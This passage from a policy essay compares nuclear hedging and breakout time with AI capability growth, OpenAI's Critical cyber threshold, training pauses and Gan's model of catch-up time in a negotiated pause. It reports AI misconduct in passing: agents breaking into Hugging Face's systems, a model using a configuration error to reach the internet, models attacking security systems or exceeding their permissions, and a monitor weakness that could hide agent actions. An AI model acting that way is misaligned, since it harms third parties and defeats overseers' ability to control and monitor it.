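| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | March 2026 | – | at least 16 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | September 2026 | 167 | – |

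Using data up to December 2025, Epoch estimates in *AI capabilities progress has sped up* that the best score has risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, nearly twice the earlier pace. Extrapolating from GPT-5 at that rate gives a score of about 166 for September 2026, and GPT-6 Astra scored 167.

Time horizons have grown much faster. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. But a correction in March cut the values for recent models by up to 20 percent, and later estimates by other organisations are closer to four months. METR considers any value above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so the figure for Claude Mythos Preview is only a lower bound, and the series can't show whether growth has stayed steady since early 2026.

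Scores on individual tests look nothing like this. ARC-AGI-3, from the ARC Prize Foundation, puts a model in unfamiliar interactive environments where it must work out the rules. People can solve all of them. When the test came out in March 2026, the best AI score was 0.5 percent. Claude Opus 5 reached 30 percent in July and GPT-6 Astra reached 63 percent in early September. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, the best score rose from about 5 percent in July 2025 to 97.6 percent in September 2026, although Epoch corrected and shortened the problem set between those dates.

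A smooth average and a sudden gain can both be real, because the relation between general capability and the score on one test is not a straight line. Epoch's index uses a model of this kind:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Here p is the expected score on a test, C is the model's general capability, D is the test's difficulty and a is how sharply the test separates strong models from weak ones. If a is 1 and C rises in steps of two, starting four below D, the expected score goes from 2 percent to 12, 50, 88 and 98 percent. Capability rises by the same amount each time, but the middle two steps produce most of the gain in score.

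The ARC-AGI-3 scores roughly fit this pattern. Converted into values of a(C − D), they are −5.3 in March, −0.8 in late July and 0.5 in early September, a rise of about 1.1 a month over the first four months and 1.0 a month after that. Three scores are too few to prove much, and developers can also raise a score by training for a new test. Scores also depend on the software around the model. Astra scored 63 percent with ARC Prize's standard software and, on the same day, 99.9 percent with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's working memory.

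A developer could predict next year's capability index to within a few points and still not know in which month a dangerous ability would appear, because an ability such as breaking into a well-defended network is more like a single test than an average. This makes it hard to stop at a safe distance. Swedish planners had the opposite difficulty, because they knew roughly what six kilograms of plutonium would do but their reactors kept falling behind schedule.

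### How OpenAI crossed its own threshold

Developers' capability thresholds are the most obvious candidates for a line. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not release a model with a High level of dangerous capability until it has sufficiently reduced the risk. If a model reaches the Critical level, OpenAI must also reduce the risk sufficiently during development, even if it plans no release.

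In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected, real-world critical systems and write working attacks on them without human help. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a protected target when given only a general goal.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* announced that the company "cannot rule out" that Astra, then unreleased, had reached this level. The company had concluded this the night before, from evaluations over the previous few days and from experts' assessments. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent, including in training.

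OpenAI then looked for firmer evidence. Astra scored 100 percent on a test of writing attacks from known flaws, but OpenAI worried that the answers might have been in the model's training data. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently, and Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws while taking it. Astra also broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI designated Astra its first Critical model.

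Astra went from "cannot rule out" to a designation in 25 days, and nobody can say on which day it crossed the line. The definition depends on words such as "many" and "hardened", so two careful evaluators could disagree about the same results. Nuclear analysts have had similar trouble deciding when a state counts as nuclear-armed. But a hedging government can at least see the next step before taking it, while OpenAI had to train Astra before it could find out that the model was over the line.

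OpenAI treats a model as Critical once it can no longer rule out that the model has reached that level. This is a sensible answer to this problem, because the company does not need proof of danger before it acts. The weakness is that OpenAI applies the rule to itself. An internal group advises, the company's leaders accept or reject the advice, and a committee of the board oversees them. In Sweden, parliament decided what the defence institute could research, but the institute still sometimes broke the rules.

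OpenAI also did not stop at the threshold. It released Astra on 3 September, two days after the designation, as its *Safety overview* (2026) records. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and OpenAI at first gave the full abilities only to a small group of testers. The company conceded that these limits would block some legitimate defensive work, as Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported. In November it launched GPT-6 Cyber, which Riley's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* (2026) describes as an Astra model built to keep vulnerability research in scope. Within about nine weeks, the ability that had put Astra over the threshold had become a product's selling point, with access through OpenAI's Daybreak programme.

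A capability threshold is more like a licensing condition for an enrichment plant than a decision to build a bomb. Crossing one required OpenAI to add safeguards before carrying on, whereas a state that crosses the nuclear line has the weapon.

### Looking for a sharper line

In late November 2026, OpenAI proposed that developers share a common set of thresholds. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had called for shared measures of progress in an essay on 22 November, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*. Days later, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman suggested basing the thresholds mainly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text:

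perplexity = e^(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

Here N is the number of text fragments in the test, and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the fragment that actually came next. A perplexity of 10 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options, so lower is better.

Perplexity would provide an exact number, whereas the Critical definition relies on adjectives. But perplexity falls smoothly as models improve, and nothing in particular happens at any one value. An agreed threshold would work like a speed limit, which is useful because everyone accepts the figure, even though danger doesn't begin there. The Critical definition describes something dangerous, but it is too imprecise to determine exactly when a model can do it.

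Perplexity is also hard to compare between laboratories and misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, Pachocki concedes, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), which draws on TechCrunch. OpenAI computed its published values with internal code, so outsiders can't check them. These flaws may explain why the company wants to use perplexity alongside other evaluations, and why its criterion for passing the first threshold is whether people can still monitor the model.

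Altman and Brockman also want to limit how far superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability, may exceed people. This is closer to a true line, because developers would stop there even if their safeguards worked. But they don't propose a level, they expect it to change as safety techniques and human abilities improve, and they leave open who would enforce it.

A better candidate is fully automated AI research, the point at which AI systems could design and train their successors without people. It would differ from the levels before it because progress would no longer depend on how many researchers a company could hire. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, an economics paper about pausing AI development, builds a model that shows why this matters. Capability, F, rises from 0, where AI automates machine-learning engineering, to 1, where it surpasses human scientists in every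 field:

dF/dt = φ(F) × (xK)^ε

K is the developer's total compute and x is the share it spends on research. Gan sets ε at one half, so quadrupling research compute only doubles the pace. Research productivity, φ(F), rises tenfold as F goes from 0 to 1 because better models help build the next ones. At full speed, going from 0 to 1 takes 18 months, about 15 for the first half and three for the second.

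These numbers describe a scenario, not a forecast, and Gan takes the 18-month figure from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The equation contains no jump, but a government that needs a year to reach a decision would experience the last three months as a jump. Sweden's government postponed its decision on the bomb and renounced the weapon ten years later.

Full automation would still be hard to date, because a laboratory would probably hand over one task after another, and people might go on approving experiments long after they had stopped contributing much. A line based on what developers do would be easier to draw than one based on what their models can do. A company could promise, for example, not to let models start large training runs without human approval. Whether it had kept that promise would be a question of fact, though outsiders would need access to check.

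No outside event is likely to show clearly that a state has crossed such a line either. After the first Soviet nuclear test in 1949, American and British aircraft collected radioactive particles on paper filters, and some senior American officials still refused to believe the test had happened. The Modern War Institute at West Point expects no equivalent for superintelligence and thinks governments would recognise it gradually and late.

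### A bomb in parts does nothing, but a model is already at work

The lack of a clear line is a problem for the hedging comparison, but a different objection could defeat it altogether. A latent bomb does nothing until somebody assembles it. Japan has held tonnes of separated plutonium for decades without causing any nuclear destruction, because it has not taken the further step of building a weapon.

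AI developers have no such step to leave out. They sell each model, use it in their own work and deploy it for governments, and the skills that make it valuable also make it dangerous. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI has since told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). On this view, developers are already running dangerous systems, not just keeping open the option to build them.

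A model that breaks into one company's network is doing on a small scale what people fear a stronger model would do on a large one. Civilian nuclear power can also do harm without any weapon being built, as in the Fukushima accident, but a reactor accident is a different kind of harm from a nuclear attack. Defenders of the comparison therefore gain little by citing such accidents.

A better reply separates the danger of having a model from the danger of training a stronger one. Gan gives each its own term in an equation for the hazard, here the monthly risk of a catastrophe:

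λ = [h(F) + k(F) × dF/dt] × e^(−S)

The state hazard, h(F), is the danger of having a model of capability F in use, and it builds up every month. The step hazard, k(F) × dF/dt, is the danger of moving to a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows, and it depends on how fast capability is rising. S is the stock of safety knowledge, which reduces both hazards.

A pause sets dF/dt to zero, which removes the step hazard but not the state hazard. Gan's illustrative scenario assumes that development at full speed carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe and that the two hazards contribute equally, so either one alone would give a 50 percent chance. Under these assumptions, a pause could leave much of the risk in place.

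Suppose the models in use at the start of a pause carry a state hazard, or chance of catastrophe while they are in use, of 1 percent a month. If nobody learned anything about safety, a year's pause would carry an 11 percent chance of catastrophe. At the rate of learning Gan assumes, the chance would be about 7 percent, and the year of safety research would cut the hazard at every later level of capability by nearly two-thirds. A pause can be worth that risk, but a country that stores plutonium faces very little danger while it waits, apart from theft or an accident.

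The objection therefore succeeds against part of the comparison. Hedging can describe a decision not to train a stronger model. It can't describe the use of the models that already exist, and what this leaves depends on who is doing the stopping:

- A follower still has a visible line in other companies' models, though it moves by about 15 index points a year. The follower is exposed to those models whether it builds its own or not.
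- A leader that declines to train a more dangerous system avoids the step hazard. It still has to manage the model it has, as OpenAI did when it restricted Astra's hacking abilities.
- Parties to a pause can choose a line that inspectors can check. Gan examines Plan A, a proposal from the AI Futures Project in which the United States and China declare their compute, let inspectors count chips and train models only in audited data centres. The line in Plan A runs between permitted and forbidden training, and existing models would stay in use on both sides.

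### The case for a dated decision

If hedging explains only part of AI development, the go/no-go model might explain the rest. In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people at most kinds of mental work. If Congress funded such a programme, a future researcher could date that decision as easily as the French prime minister's order of 1954.

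*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) opposes racing but sets out the case for it carefully. Supporters believe that AGI is feasible soon, that it would give whoever controls it a decisive strategic advantage (enough superiority to dominate the world), that it matters greatly which country gains this advantage, and that a rival is racing or soon will be. The paper argues that only such an advantage gives the race a finishing line, since nobody can win a race for a larger economy. If AGI gave its owner a large but temporary lead, rivals could catch up, and there would be no single moment for a government to aim at.

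Supporters also point to a possible intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI research, which produces better AI that improves it further. If that happened quickly, a single decision about whether to let it run would matter more than years of gradual growth. This is the strongest argument for the go/no-go model, and it depends on how much AI systems speed up research when compute is limited. Gan assumes a tenfold gain in productivity. With a much smaller gain, progress would depend mostly on the supply of chips, and the final stage would be more like the gradual growth before it.

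Companies, meanwhile, already face real yes-or-no choices:

- On 18 August 2026, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI disclosed that it had paused one kind of training for two weeks and was still holding back its largest planned run. It restarted the held run on 28 August.
- In September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access, OpenAI stopped training its most capable models. It resumed on 1 October, 11 days later, as The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reported.
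- Late that month, Reuters reported, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI kept the base model, the version that pretraining produces before a developer shapes its behaviour.
- Anthropic delayed pretraining of new frontier models by six weeks. It told TechCrunch that this had nothing to do with any security incident, according to InfoCom.

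People made these decisions on specific dates and could have chosen otherwise. OpenAI says its September pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage, so the decisions were not merely symbolic. But they were about when and under what conditions to continue, not whether to have the technology at all. A researcher who coded each one as a "no" to the technology would have to code a "yes" a few weeks later.

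OpenAI's clearest refusal, in the case of GPT-6.1 Astra, was based on the model's behaviour rather than its capability. In internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within the limits of what it had permission to do. The original Astra, although rated Critical, had been better at this. In a test that tempted models to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving a very hard task, its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, attempted an attack 56 percent of the time, and the original Astra never did. A line based only on capability would therefore not have covered OpenAI's reason for refusing.

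Because OpenAI kept the base model, it could train a better-behaved version without repeating the most expensive stage. This looks like Sweden's "freedom of action", in which the government put off the weapon and kept the preparations. But Sweden kept its option open for about ten years, and Japan, if it is hedging, has done so for more than fifty. OpenAI's held run and its September pause each ended within weeks, so they are more accurately called delays than hedges.

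OpenAI also decided for itself when it was safe to resume. It had told teams of AI agents to try to escape their restricted environments, and it fixed the flaws they found. In October, METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, disclosed weaknesses they had found in a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from monitors. OpenAI told them it had patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified the fixes.

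The crash-programme argument has a similar weakness. The Manhattan Project started without a bomb industry, whereas a government AI project would start from models that companies had already trained and sold. The decision to launch it would change how fast the work went and who controlled it, but much of the capability would already exist.

### Danger before anyone arrives

*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection for Perry World House and RAND, presents conflicting views on what makes the race dangerous. Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, argues that the greatest danger is a long, ambiguous period before AGI. Rivals can't count models the way they count missiles, so each may assume the worst about the other and act too soon. She thinks full AGI is 15 to 30 years away. She also thinks a faster race would be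 safer, as long as states could follow one another's progress through published tests and the scale of training.

Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, thinks speed is the danger. He predicted in 2025 that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. He points out that companies sometimes held models back for many months before release, while outside testers now often get only days or weeks. Racing faster would shorten testing further.

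Brundage has the better evidence on speed, since companies' behaviour in 2026 gives little sign that competition makes them more open. OpenAI complained in November that it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories followed comparable standards. But he and Kreps favour the same one of the two nuclear models, since both expect serious danger before anyone has AGI, in years that a go/no-go study would record as zeros.

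Kreps's remedy depends on the ambiguity ending, and her own historical example gives reason to doubt that it will. She attributes the crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba between 1945 and 1962 to deep uncertainty between Washington and Moscow. The United States had the bomb throughout that period and the Soviet Union had tested one by 1949, so even an unmistakable weapon did not end the uncertainty. The arrival of AGI would probably be less distinct, and governments could still be arguing about whether it had arrived while already relying on it.

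## Measuring the time left: breakout in nuclear programmes and catch-up in AI

A government watching a hedging rival wants to know how long it would have to react if the rival changed its mind. In nuclear policy, the usual measure is breakout time, the time a state would need to produce enough weapons-grade material for one bomb once it decided to. The closest equivalent in AI is catch-up time, the time a trailing programme would need to reach the leader's level if the leader stood still. Both measures divide the remaining distance by the speed of progress.

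### Breakout time and what it leaves out

For a nuclear programme the calculation is:

T = (M − S) / r

M is the amount of weapons-grade material one bomb needs, S is the amount the state already has, and r is the amount it can produce in a month. A state that has 8 units, makes 2 a month and needs 20 for a bomb has a breakout time of six months. Real estimates are more complicated because partly enriched uranium also counts towards the total.

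Before the nuclear agreement of 2015, the Obama administration estimated Iran's breakout time at two to three months. The negotiators wanted at least a year, so that other governments could detect a violation and respond before Iran had enough material for a bomb. Iran shipped about 11 tonnes of enriched uranium to Russia and agreed to keep no more than 300 kilograms. The United States left the agreement in 2018, and Iran began exceeding its limits the next year. In May 2025, a month before the attacks on Iran's enrichment plants, the US Defense Intelligence Agency estimated that Iran probably needed less than a week to produce enough material for a bomb.

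The one-week breakout estimate covers only the time needed to enrich the uranium. In June 2025 Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, said Iran could have a weapon within a few months or a year, while CNN reported that US intelligence thought Iran was up to three years from being able to build one and deliver it to a target. Weaponization and delivery account for most of the difference between a week and three years.

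The formula also assumes that the state uses only plants that outsiders know about. A secret plant would raise r by an amount that foreign analysts could not include in their calculations.

Japan shows how misleading breakout time can be. If its reactor-grade plutonium is usable in a bomb, Japan has had more than enough for decades, so its breakout time is zero. Yet Japanese officials once estimated that building a prototype warhead would take three to five years. Whole weapons projects take longer. Jacques Hymans calculates that those launched before 1970 took about seven years on average, and that the three successful ones launched since then took about seventeen.

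A short breakout time also does not mean that a state is about to build a bomb. Colin Kahl, then a senior Pentagon official, told Congress in early 2023 that Iran's breakout time was about 12 days. It stayed roughly that short for more than two years, yet in March 2025 American intelligence agencies still judged that Iran was not building a weapon. Other governments could use breakout time to estimate how quickly they would have to act if Iran decided to build one.

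### Comparing latency across countries

An analyst needs detailed data on a country's plants and stocks to estimate its breakout time. Researchers comparing every country over several decades have to use cruder measures.

In *Almost nuclear*, Fuhrmann and Tkach (2015) searched for enrichment and reprocessing plants in each of the 69 countries that had built a research reactor, and counted a plant only if at least two independent sources confirmed it. They found 241 plants in 31 countries between 1939 and 2012, and ten of those countries built nuclear weapons.

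Their method addresses Sagan's criticism that earlier counts ignored the ability to make fissile material. Jo and Gartzke's index of industrial and technical capacity, for example, gave Colombia, Peru, Thailand and Venezuela the highest possible latency score for 2001, although none of them could make fissile material.

In their analysis, Fuhrmann and Tkach treat any country with a working plant as latent, so one small laboratory counts as much as an industrial complex. About 40 percent of the plants are laboratories. The dataset records each plant's size, so researchers can set a stricter test. Missing plants are harder to correct for. Twenty-one of the 31 countries built at least one plant in secret, and there may be other plants that nobody has found.

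Smith and Spaniel (2020), in *Introducing ν-CLEAR*, object that existing measures treat every indicator as equally informative. They estimate a country's nuclear proficiency with a method from educational testing, which infers a student's ability from the questions the student gets right. The chance that a country carries out an activity, such as enriching uranium, depends on the gap between its proficiency and the activity's difficulty. This gap is multiplied by a factor, a, which is larger for activities that separate proficient countries sharply from the rest. Smith and Spaniel then find the proficiency that best explains what each country did. Epoch's index of AI capability uses the same kind of equation, with AI models in place of countries.

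Suppose one country's proficiency is one point above an activity's difficulty and another's is one point below. If a is 2, the stronger country has an 88 percent chance of carrying out the activity and the weaker one 12 percent, so success is good evidence of proficiency. If a is 0.3, the chances are 57 and 43 percent, and success is very weak evidence.

A public copy of the data, *v_clear_df*, has 16 yes-or-no variables for each country and year. In 1938 the United States had uranium, metalworking, chemicals, nitric acid, electricity and explosives, but no nuclear engineering. Enrichment first appears in the data in 1941 and reprocessing in 1943. The United States had the industrial capacities before the Manhattan Project began, as did many countries that never tried to build a bomb.

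According to a summary by Martinec, in *Almost Nuclear*, Smith and Spaniel found reprocessing to be a relatively noisy indicator, along with power plants and exploration of weapons. Fuhrmann and Tkach, by contrast, treat a reprocessing plant as enough to make a country latent. Reprocessing can be a noisy indicator and still matter, because no country can make a plutonium bomb without it, but many countries reprocessed fuel on a small scale without acquiring the other skills a bomb needs.

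Neither measure gives a time in months. For AI, economists and forecasters have directly estimated how long a rival would need to catch up, although they have far less history to work from.

### How a follower catches up

Gan calculates catch-up time to test Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal for a pause. In the project's *AI 2040*, which it calls a recommendation and not a prediction, the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. They reach an agreement in 2029, pause when AI matches top human experts in 2035, and restart five years later. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* calls Plan A an arms control deal that would let each country work on safety without worrying that the other was racing ahead. Daniel Kokotajlo, who heads the AI Futures Project, told Semafor that his group were "not exactly de-growthers" and that the benefits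 of AI depended on avoiding its risks.

In Gan's model a follower advances in two ways, through its own research and by absorbing what the leader has already discovered, which Gan calls diffusion:

dF_B/dt = a_B × e^(γt) × φ(F_B)/φ(0) + δ × (F − F_B)

F is the leader's capability and F_B is the follower's. The first term is the follower's own research, which starts at speed a_B, grows with the follower's computing power at rate γ, and benefits from better models through φ. The second term is diffusion, which closes a fixed share δ of the remaining gap each month, about 10.6 percent in Gan's main example.

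The follower in that example is six months behind, meaning it has reached the level the leader had six months ago. If the leader halts, the follower needs 12 months to catch up, because diffusion slows as the gap closes.

As a simplified example, suppose the follower is 6 units behind the leader and at first gains 1 unit a month, 0.8 through diffusion and 0.2 through its own research. Diffusion slows as the gap narrows because the follower has fewer of the leader's discoveries left to absorb. When 3 units remain, diffusion has halved and the follower gains only 0.6 units a month. It closes the first half of the gap in just under four months but needs more than eight for the second half.

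The 12-month estimate is therefore sensitive to how much the follower depends on the leader. In Gan's main example, diffusion supplies 81 percent of the follower's initial progress, but this share is implied by the model, and nobody has measured it. A follower six months behind that relied entirely on its own research and kept pace with the leader would need only six months.

### Why the time shrinks during a pause

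When both countries pause, the capability gap stays the same. But Gan assumes they keep installing chips, with total compute doubling every six months. Since quadrupling research compute only doubles the pace of research, each country's potential research speed doubles every year. A follower that broke the agreement late would start with the same capabilities as one that broke it early, but would advance faster.

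The table compares Gan's catch-up times with a simplified calculation in which the follower has only its own research.

| Months into the pause | Gan's model (months to catch up) | Own research only (months to catch up) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 12 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 9.3 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 7.0 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 5.2 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 3.9 |

The last column is simple arithmetic. Call the follower's speed at the start of the pause 1 unit a month. If that speed doubles smoothly over a year, the follower covers 17.3 units in the year, so 17.3 is the distance it has to close. After a year's pause it starts at 2 units a month and covers the same distance in 7.0 months. After two years it starts at 4 and needs 3.9. In general, after a pause of d months, the time is:

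T = 12 × log₂(1 + 2^(−d/12))

Gan's formula for two rivals of equal capability gives the same results when a cheat needs a 12-month lead to gain a decisive advantage.

Gan's main figures fall more slowly because compute speeds up the follower's own research but not diffusion. In the model, a follower with a hundred times as many chips still absorbs 10.6 percent of the gap each month. After two years its catch-up time is 48 percent of what it was at the start, compared with 32 percent in the simplified version.

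This assumption is doubtful, because one common way of copying a stronger model is to generate many of its answers and train another model on them, which takes compute. If diffusion also speeds up as chips accumulate, the true figures are closer to the last column.

Gan also assumes that both sides stop adopting each other's discoveries during the pause. Inspectors might prevent new training runs, but they would struggle to stop engineers from reading papers, changing jobs or working out how the leader built its last model. The follower could obey every rule and still end the pause knowing more about how to build its next model. Much of a country's nuclear latency similarly consists of expertise, which safeguards agreements do not limit.

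However, compute probably would not keep doubling every six months through a long pause. Over five years, the length of Plan A's pause, that rate would multiply each country's compute by about a thousand, and the simplified formula would give a catch-up time of 16 days, close to Kahl's estimate for Iran. Chip factories and power grids could not easily support such growth, and companies forbidden to train larger models would have less reason to pay for it. With slower growth the catch-up time would be longer, but it would still shrink as long as research compute grew.

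### When the agreement fails

A shorter catch-up time leaves less time to respond to cheating. If inspectors need ten months to discover a secret programme, the leader would find out about one begun at the start of the pause before the follower caught up. A year into the pause, the follower would need only 8.61 months to catch up, so inspectors would discover the programme after it had succeeded.

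To find out when cooperation breaks down, Gan gives each country a value for each outcome. Keeping to the pause is worth 2.5, an unanswered breakout is worth 3.2 and an open race is worth 1.0. A country that cheats and gets caught in time ends up in the race. If p is the chance of catching a cheat in time, cheating is worth:

p × 1.0 + (1 − p) × 3.2

This equals 2.5 when p is about 32 percent, so at that chance of detection a country gains nothing by cheating. But inspectors have to reach that chance within the follower's catch-up time. As that time shrinks, they need to detect cheating faster, which costs more. Once it falls below 6.89 months, the necessary monitoring costs more than either country gains from the agreement. In Gan's main example, this happens 18.9 months into the pause.

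| Change to the example | Last month in which the agreement can work |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Both countries do equal, verified safety research | 25.5 |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader and does all its own research | Never |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |

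The six-month lag and 12-month catch-up time behind these dates are judgements by the AI Futures Project, and Gan chose the values of survival and control without evidence. The example also covers a 36-month pause that begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering, whereas Plan A's pause would be longer and begin at a more advanced stage. Gan's dates therefore can't predict how long Plan A would last. The finding that the time shrinks is much more reliable than any of the dates, because it assumes only that compute keeps growing and helps research.

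Even in the model, catching up may not gain the follower much. If the follower cheats from the first day and the leader waits out the full 36 months, the follower overtakes the leader. But it then has nobody to copy, and the leader, once it restarts, still reaches the top of the capability scale first, at month 39.6. A breakout therefore helps the follower only if a temporary lead is useful in itself, for instance in a military crisis. That is plausible if the lead is in an AI system that is very good at attacking computer networks, but less so if the main benefit goes to whoever first builds a far stronger system.

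A 32 percent chance of detection may not satisfy a government either, since a cheat would still succeed about two times in three. Gan's calculation requires only that cheating not benefit the cheat on average, and a government that feared a permanent defeat would want a much higher chance of detection.

The leader must also be willing to restart development after it catches the follower cheating. Gan's example assumes that governments see a 40 percent chance that a race ends in catastrophe. In the underlying scenario the chance is 80 percent, and a leader who believed that would rather let the follower cheat than join the race. Its threat to restart would become believable only after about six months of safety research, and the agreement would then work from month 6.1 to month 10.4. The governments most worried about AI would thus be the least able to deter cheating in the early months.

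Countries can also lengthen catch-up time without an agreement. In Gan's model, halving the rate of diffusion, for example through better security at the leading laboratories, adds 2.9 months. Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity, roughly the aim of chip export restrictions, adds 1.3 months.

### How far behind are the followers?

Gan's six-month lag is reasonably close to published estimates for real models. Epoch AI estimated in late 2025 that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, were about three months behind the overall frontier on average. In January 2026 it estimated that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to fourteen months. The UK AI Security Institute, in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, used outside data to put the lag for open models at four to eight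 months.

All these estimates predate the strongest models of 2026, so they may no longer hold. They also rest on release dates and test scores, so they understate the gap when a follower trains for the tests or a leader keeps its best model in-house for months. When OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, for example, its best public model lagged behind what the company could build.

More importantly, Epoch and the institute measure how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level. This differs from catch-up time because the leader has since kept advancing and producing discoveries for the follower to absorb. By the constant-speed version of Gan's formula, a seven-month lag means a catch-up time of seven months if the follower does all its own research, and about 14 months if diffusion supplies four-fifths of its progress. A government planning a pause would need to know which case is closer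 to China's, and it can't determine that from test scores.

### Capping the stock and capping the speed

The 2015 agreement with Iran limited both parts of the breakout formula. It capped the stock of uranium, which inspectors could weigh, and restricted the plants that set the rate of production. While those limits held, Iran came no closer to having enough material for a bomb.

Breakout time can also shrink under a nuclear agreement. The limits on Iran's enrichment capacity were due to loosen after ten years, and President Obama acknowledged in April 2015 that breakout time could shrink "almost down to zero" by the thirteenth to fifteenth year. But the negotiators had agreed to that schedule and could have bargained for a longer one. In Gan's pause, the time left shrinks without anyone's agreement if companies keep building data centres.

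An AI agreement could also cap compute. Chips are physical objects, and Plan A already has inspectors counting them. In Gan's equation, if research capacity stops growing, γ is zero and the catch-up time stays the same however long the pause lasts. That time would also be longer than 12 months, because the 12-month figure includes the chips a follower adds while catching up. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a proposal from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would limit the scale of training runs and track AI chips to verify the limit. A limit on training alone would not keep the catch-up time fixed, since a country could obey it for years while its stock of chips grew, then break it with far more compute than it had at the start.

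A cap on chips would be much more expensive than a cap on enriched uranium. Iran had little civilian use for most of the uranium it gave up, but the chips that would shorten a breakout are also used to run existing models for customers. The two countries would have to either give up much of the growth in ordinary AI services to keep the response time from shrinking, or accept a shorter pause.

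## Deniability: what outsiders can tell from dual-use activity

A short breakout time does not show that a government wants a bomb, and hedgers take advantage of this. Every plant they build has a civilian purpose, which may well be the real one, so when they deny any interest in a bomb, outsiders can't prove them wrong. China's dispute with Japan over plutonium is one example.

How much an observer should learn from a new plant depends on how much more likely a hedger is to build it than a country that only wants electricity:

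new odds = old odds × (chance that a hedger would do this ÷ chance that a non-hedger would)

An analyst trying to work out a state's intentions will generally learn more from a small activity with no good civilian explanation than from a large one that has several. To use invented numbers, suppose an analyst thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a country is keeping a weapons option open. If 90 percent of hedgers would build an enrichment plant, and so would 60 percent of similar countries with no interest in weapons, learning of the plant raises the estimate to only 14 percent. If 30 percent of hedgers would have a secret team studying warheads, but only 1 percent of the other countries would, finding such a team instead would raise the estimate to 77 percent.

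### How inspectors got past Iran's denials

From 2002, inspectors grew increasingly concerned that military organisations in Iran were doing undeclared nuclear work. In 2015 they set out their conclusions in the IAEA's *Final Assessment on Past and Present Outstanding Issues regarding Iran’s Nuclear Programme*.

The IAEA's best evidence was about people and organisations. According to information from member states and the agency's own inquiries, the work began in the late 1980s at a Physics Research Centre, and by the early 2000s Mohsen Fakhrizadeh was leading it under the AMAD Plan. Iran denied that the AMAD Plan existed, but confirmed much of what the agency had learned about the organisations involved. The IAEA trusted its information because many independent sources agreed on the technical content, the individuals and the dates.

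Iran also gave specific explanations, which were easier to test than a general denial. The agency suspected that in 2000 Iran had installed a chamber for explosive tests in a building at the Parchin military site. Iran said the building had always stored chemicals for making explosives, but samples from it contained none of the compounds that long-term storage would leave. When Iran disputed the agency's satellite images, the agency bought more, which also indicated a large cylindrical object there in the summer of 2000. By September 2015 the cylinder was gone. Iran had spent more than three years demolishing and rebuilding parts of the location, and the agency said this had "seriously undermined" its ability to verify anything there.

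Equipment was less revealing. The agency examined several technologies that a weapons programme would need and accepted that some had other uses as well.

The IAEA concluded that Iran had run a coordinated effort relevant to developing a nuclear explosive until the end of 2003, and that some activities continued afterwards. The work did not get beyond feasibility studies, scientific studies and the acquisition of certain skills. The agency had no credible indications that such work continued after 2009, or that Iran had diverted nuclear material to it. In May 2025 the agency revised part of this assessment, reporting that some of the early work had used nuclear material Iran never declared.

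Although its investigation succeeded, the agency did not say whether Iran was a hider, whose leaders had decided to build a bomb, or a hedger, whose leaders only wanted to be able to. The investigation also finished twelve years after the coordinated effort stopped.

Iran continued to deny that it had sought a bomb. USIP's *UN Report on Iran's Past Nuclear Program* reports that its deputy foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said the assessment confirmed Iran's full cooperation and that a bomb had never been part of its defence doctrine. The agency's board adopted a resolution on the assessment that December, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA adopts final assessment on Iranian nuclear program*. Both sides had reason to end the inquiry, because Iran had agreed to it on the day it concluded the 2015 nuclear deal. Deniability was useful even to Iran's opponents, because it let Iran accept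 limits without confessing to anything.

### Why some dual-use technologies are easier to limit

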